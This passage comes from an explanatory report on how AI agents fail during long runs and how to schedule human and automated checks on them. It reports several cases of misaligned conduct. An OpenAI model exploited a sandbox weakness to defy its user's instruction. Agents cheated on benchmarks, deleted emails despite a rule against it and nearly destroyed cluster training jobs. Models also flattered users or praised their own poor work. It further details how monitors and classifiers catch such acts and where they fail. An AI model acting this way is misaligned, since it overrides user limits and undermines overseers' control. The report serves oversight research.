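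The word "continue", which the agent had not received before compaction, may have caused some of the deletions. Losing the rule was also only part of the problem, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the user repeated the rule right after compaction. In at least one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

Across a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept only 17% of such rules. Summaries probably keep more in ordinary use. To build long histories, the team often joined unrelated conversations, about 128 in the most extreme set, and placed the rule in the first one. It could be reasonable for a summary to leave out an instruction that old, since it may have expired. But even in real coding sessions, the best method kept only 28.6% of the rules.

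Stronger models omit fewer rules when they summarize a long session, but they still omit some. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two, even though the harness prompted the models to include lasting constraints. On average, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted 0.5 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.7.

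Part of the rise between the first summary and the tenth may be because the GPT models, which lost more rules, also compacted often and so may dominate the later averages. But a rule that one summary omits is also unlikely to return in the next, since the agent writes each summary from the last one.

Task performance barely declined. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored similarly whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. The agents could recover their progress by reading their own files, but the rules existed only in the context. Agents in this experiment began to cheat before the first compaction, so losing the rules does not explain why they started.

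Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They dropped only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The study did not measure whether the agents then did anything the users had forbidden.

This failure is like a poor handover between shifts, not fatigue, because a fully rested colleague with the same incomplete notes would make the same mistake. The remedy is to store the rules separately from the summary and add them back word for word. In Chen's experiment, this took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations. Wang and colleagues used a separate program to collect the rules, which preserved over 90% of them.

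### Safeguards in long conversations

Chatbots' safeguards can also weaken over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but give a harmful answer many messages later. The model's training stays the same, but the growing text changes how it responds, possibly through any of the four causes.

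OpenAI has since reported improvements, though its figures are hard to compare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen as likely to cause failures. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it reported that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The later announcement gives no starting rates, and the tests must have been different, because a success rate of 95% cannot rise by half.

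A question can seem harmless on its own but alarming given what the user said an hour earlier, so a longer conversation sometimes gives the model more reason for caution. For the May update, OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect such warning signs and added short, temporary notes that carry them into later conversations.

Anthropic has published more detailed results for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The table shows how often its models responded appropriately.

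| Model | Single message with clear risk | Longer conversation | Taking over an older model's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The columns use different scenarios and standards, so the lower scores for longer conversations do not show that models get worse as a conversation goes on. The differences between models are more informative. Opus 4.1 did almost as well as its successors on single messages but far worse in both kinds of conversation, so a test of single messages would have missed most of the successors' improvement.

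The last column tests whether models copy bad behavior from earlier in a conversation. The conversations came from older Claude models, which had sometimes responded badly, and Anthropic explains that a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Newer models did not always change course. In a similar test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Opus 4.5 corrected itself only 10% of the time and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Anthropic thinks these results reflect a trade-off between warmth and pushback. It had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction.

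The subject of a conversation can matter as much as its length. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work by Li and others in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a similar change in the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B over conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character when it helped with code or writing, but moved far from it in philosophical discussions of AI and in conversations with emotionally distressed users. Fatigue from the number of turns should have affected the coding and writing conversations too. The study measured the model's internal state and did not measure whether its safeguards failed.

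OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a related weakness in its agents, which were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. OpenAI says that training its models to remember instructions kept one of them within its limits for longer, but it gives no figures. Froger and others also reduced a decline through training.

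## Whether to time human checks around an agent's decline

Agents do fail on long runs, but many of the failures don't track elapsed time. An agent may lose a rule when the harness summarises its context, copy its own earlier mistake, or make an error that was just as likely in the first minute. So a supervisor can't rely on leaving an agent alone at first and checking more closely later, as they could if agents tired the way people do. They still have to decide when to check the work and what to do afterwards.

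### Checks and resets

In a check, a person, a test or another model examines the agent's work for errors, and if there are none, the agent continues in the same state as before. A reset changes the agent's state without examining the work, so a bug the agent has already written into a file is still there when the fresh session starts. Many arrangements combine the two, like the one in which alternating agents got both an empty context and a final review, which makes it hard to tell whether the check or the reset helped.

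Whether a reset helps depends on how the hazard rate changes during a run. Suppose that a reset loses no work and returns the hazard rate to its starting value. On the Weibull curve, an agent that has one reset halfway through a task of length T succeeds with probability

P = exp(−2 · (T / 2s)^k)

For a task that the agent would finish half the time without a reset, the effect of a reset depends on k. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the reset changes nothing. If k is 1.5, the hazard rate rises during the run and the reset increases the success rate to 61%. If k is 0.6, the hazard rate falls and the reset lowers the success rate to 40%, because the agent has to get through the risky opening phase twice.

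The fits to METR's data put k at about 0.6 for most agents, which is compatible with resets that help, hurt or do nothing. A falling average hazard rate seems to count against resets, but the average can fall even while an agent tires on every task, as in the earlier example that mixed easy and hard tasks, and resets would then help throughout. To find out how resets affect a particular agent, its operator would have to run the same tasks with and without them, choosing at random which runs get one.

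Checks don't depend on this. They are useful whenever errors happen and somebody can still do something about them.

### How often to check an agent that never tires

Operators of large computers face a similar problem. They save the state of a long calculation now and then, so that a crash destroys only the work since the last save. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. John Young published a simple rule for the best interval in 1974. Applied to checks on an agent, it is

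interval = √(2 × cost of a check × mean time between errors)

The rule comes from adding the time spent on checks to the time lost to errors. If a check takes c minutes and happens every T minutes, checking takes c/T minutes for each minute of work. If an error occurs every M minutes on average and wastes half an interval, errors waste T/(2M) minutes for each minute of work. The total is smallest when T is √(2cM).

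With a five-minute check and one error every 240 minutes, the best interval between checks is about 49 minutes. Checks and wasted work then each take up about 10% of the agent's working time. The exact interval doesn't matter much, since checking every 20 minutes or every two hours would raise the total from 20% to 29%.

This calculation assumes that an error is equally likely at every moment, so it does not depend on fatigue. Regular checks are still worthwhile because an error spoils more of the later work the longer it goes unnoticed.

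Several of the rule's other assumptions fit computers better than agents. A crash is obvious at once, but a bug an agent introduces may go unnoticed until someone looks. The average loss is still half an interval if the checker can find where the mistake began and keep everything before it, but it doubles if the agent has to redo the whole interval. The rule also assumes that every check finds every error and that a minute of the checker's time counts the same as a minute of the agent's. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the best interval.

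| Assumption | Best interval |
|---|---|
| Original example | 49 minutes |
| An error means redoing the whole interval | 35 minutes |
| Each check finds only half of the errors present | 28 minutes |
| The checker's time costs ten times as much as the agent's | 155 minutes |
| Errors are twice as frequent | 35 minutes |

The last row shows that a moderate decline would matter little. If an agent's error rate doubled late in a run, the ideal interval between checks would shorten from 49 minutes to 35. A supervisor unaware of the decline who kept checking every 49 minutes would see the total overhead in that part of the run rise to 31%, compared with 29% on the ideal schedule. Timing checks around fatigue becomes important only if the decline is severe. If errors became ten times as frequent, for example, the best interval would be about 15 minutes.

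The rule does not work for irreversible harm, because it treats an error as lost time. If an agent emails a confidential contract to the wrong person, the harm is the disclosure, and a check half an hour later cannot undo it, even if the interval was well chosen.

### Elapsed time, steps and tokens

Time is the easiest trigger to use. People can plan around an hourly check, and it limits how long an error can grow unnoticed. It also makes sense to check an agent after a long pause, because its information may be out of date even though the pause does nothing to the model. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for the goods to arrive, and in the meantime the supplier may raise the price or ask a question.

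Prakash recommends that the program record the result of every step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again, skips the steps it has completed and rebuilds its state from the record. But this doesn't check the work. If the agent ordered the wrong part before the crash, the program will restore that mistake too.

For much everyday work, a 49-minute timer would almost never go off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. In January 2026, only about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, though that cutoff had been 25 minutes a few months earlier. Most users therefore had a chance to look at the work every minute or so. Timers matter more for agents that people leave running overnight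 or for days.

Steps are usually a better measure of risk than minutes. An agent that makes 200 edits in an hour has had many more chances to go wrong than one that spends the hour waiting for a training job to finish. If errors occur at a constant rate per step, the interval rule works just as well with steps in place of minutes.

The best argument for timing checks by token count is that harnesses usually compact the context when it reaches a certain size. Compaction is a known risk because summaries often omit rules, which agents are then more likely to break. A check right after compaction could compare the summary with the user's original instructions and catch omissions before the agent acts on them. A program could do most of this comparison. The case for a check every 50,000 tokens is weaker, because models differ so much in how well they handle long contexts.

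### A schedule that went out of date

Another option is to check whenever the agent finishes a stage of the work, when there is something complete to test. Anthropic tried this in its harness for building whole applications. One agent built the software, and a second, the evaluator, clicked through the running program as a user would and reported faults. With Claude Opus 4.5, each stage added one feature, and the evaluator tested the program after every stage. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on the criteria for finishing it. There were 27 for one stage, a level editor for a video game maker.

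The engineer also had a single agent build the game maker. Its version looked reasonable, but the games did not respond to the player's input. The full harness produced a version that could run a playable game, but it cost over 20 times as much. The harness also included a planning agent, so the comparison does not show how much the evaluator contributed or whether it needed to run after every stage.

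When the engineer dropped the stages for Opus 4.6, they moved the evaluator to the end of the run. In one test, the agents built a music production program in about four hours for $124, and the builder worked for over two hours without stages. The evaluator still found serious gaps: users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and after another round of building, the record button still captured no sound. The final check was in practice a short series of checks and repairs.

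The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. With the newer model, some tasks no longer needed checking. This is one engineer's experience with a few applications, but it fits the interval rule. If a new model makes errors a quarter as often, the best interval between checks doubles, from 49 minutes to 98. A company that set its schedule from a sound study of last year's agents would probably check at the wrong times.

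The value of a check also depends on how reliable the checker is. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems, then reasoned that they were unimportant and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer had to read its logs and revise its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable.

### Warning signs in the agent's work

Most scheduled checks fall on work that is fine. A supervisor could instead check when the agent shows signs of trouble, such as repeated failures, a sudden change of plan or an admission of doubt. Such signs can be informative. Search agents' answers were better on average when researchers discarded attempts that ended with the agent admitting doubt.

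Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. The more frequent stops on hard tasks are useful, but they may not come at the right moments, and some of the questions may be unnecessary.

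An agent's account of its own work is not a reliable enough warning of problems to use alone. Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise what they have produced even when it is plainly mediocre. An agent that has misunderstood the task may also show no doubt. Some of the warning signs therefore have to come from outside the agent.

OpenAI built such a system in 2026 after trouble with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was entered in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions were to submit to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block such access, and then posted its result.

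This failure is almost the opposite of fatigue, because the model caused trouble by persisting at an obstacle where earlier models had given up. With checks every 49 minutes, at least one would have fallen within that hour, but the checker would still have had to notice what the model was attempting.

OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the agent is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. It checks the whole run because each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces a result the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the agent continue.

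OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. It published no detection rate, and the model did not always misbehave the same way in the replay. One missed command would have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop, but it timed out before it ran, so the low rating partly reflects luck.

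By October, OpenAI had a layered monitoring system. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a response by people. Continuous monitoring like this largely removes the question of when to check, because software can read everything and people look only when it finds something. It also makes the agent's supposed fatigue less relevant, because if the agent does get worse after six hours, it should trigger more alarms from then on, even if no one predicted the decline.

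Monitoring is weakest at catching work that is wrong but looks normal. A monitor that checks for broken rules will not detect that an agent has chosen the wrong database for a project, and the agent may build on that choice for days.

### The stakes of the next action

Some actions should be checked no matter how long the agent has been working. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that selects actions to check mainly by the damage they could do. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo those changes later. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

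The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence it. A quick first stage flags anything suspicious, and a second stage reasons about the flagged actions. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks a person. The system thus checks each action by its stakes and treats repeated blocks as a warning sign.

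Auto mode has caught some serious mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session in which an agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. The session's length may have contributed to the mistake, but flagging the commands didn't depend on knowing whether it had.

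The second stage makes the system less annoying but a little less safe. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents at Anthropic, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. The full system also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

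Requiring human approval only for high-stakes actions would cause few interruptions, because dangerous actions are rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 400 actions would need approval about three times. The estimate is rough because a model made it from individual actions, without seeing the sequence each belonged to, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

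An action's stakes are the best trigger for a human check meant to prevent irreversible harm, because the check comes before the action. They are a poor trigger for finding bad work, because a mistaken assumption in a program's design may never involve a dangerous command. Finding that kind of mistake takes a test, a stage review or a regular check.

### The person doing the checking

People are not very good at approving an agent's actions one by one. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change by default, and Anthropic reports that they approved 97% of these requests. That doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless, and a perfectly attentive user might approve 97% too.

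A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone.

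In this experiment, the human checkers got worse over long sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the software classifier's rate on the same commands did not change.

Fatigue is only one possible explanation. After dozens of harmless requests, people may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too, as they do when watching for rare signals in vigilance experiments. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, though not for what.

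Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it wanted to make automatic approval the default. Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

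Too many requests can also lead people to stop checking altogether. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had created a rule that let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off. This is understandable, since Anthropic estimates that the average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool.

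Under the interval rule, a checker who finds half of the errors should check every 28 minutes, rather than the 49 minutes for one who finds them all. But if frequent requests make people less attentive, the extra checks may lower the share of errors they find, and beyond some point more checks make supervision worse.

People seem more willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of requests to approve single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work. Users may have been expressing preferences more often than catching errors, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes. But a mistake in a plan can spoil all the work that follows, so a check at the start of a run may save more work than any later check. A schedule based on fatigue would instead concentrate checks late in the run.

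Experienced users also move away from approving every step. In Anthropic's data, new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching the agent and stepping in, although they may also have been giving it harder tasks, which need more correction.

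A model classified the reasons people gave the agent for stopping it, and those reasons do not suggest that people were responding to a fatigue-like decline. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. These figures do not show how far into a run the interruptions came, so they can't be used to tell whether users found more to correct as the hours passed.

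Anthropic argues on this basis against rules requiring a person to approve every action, and says that people should instead be able to step in when it matters. The experiment with planted commands supports the first claim, but the second is harder to assess because the interruption data do not show how many errors the experienced users missed.

### Limits on working hours

Airlines and haulage companies deal with fatigue by limiting how long people work, but these limits may not be a good model for agents because they depend on sleep and the body clock as well as hours worked. Under US rules, a pilot on a standard airline crew may be on duty for up to 14 hours when the duty starts between 7 a.m. and noon, but for no more than nine when it starts between midnight and 4 a.m. US truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours after ten consecutive hours off duty.

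An agent has no body clock or sleep debt, so a forced break would achieve nothing. A limit on session length makes sense only if it comes with a reset and the operator has tested that resets help that particular model. Otherwise, the limit may discard useful context without any benefit.

The people who check agents do need sleep, even though overnight runs make it tempting to wake them. Nuro, a company that uses Claude Code for research, has its agents work overnight and return finished changes for review in the morning, according to Anthropic. This leaves errors undiscovered for longer than they would be under the interval rule, but it lets the reviewer sleep. The trade is reasonable if an automated check blocks dangerous actions overnight and the rest of the work is easy to redo.

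Within a working day, limiting how many requests a person handles in a row may be more useful than limiting how many hours an agent runs. In the experiment, detection fell by more than two-thirds after 50 requests. The experiment did not test whether a break would have restored it. Such a test would help show whether the testers were tired or had learned to expect harmless commands.
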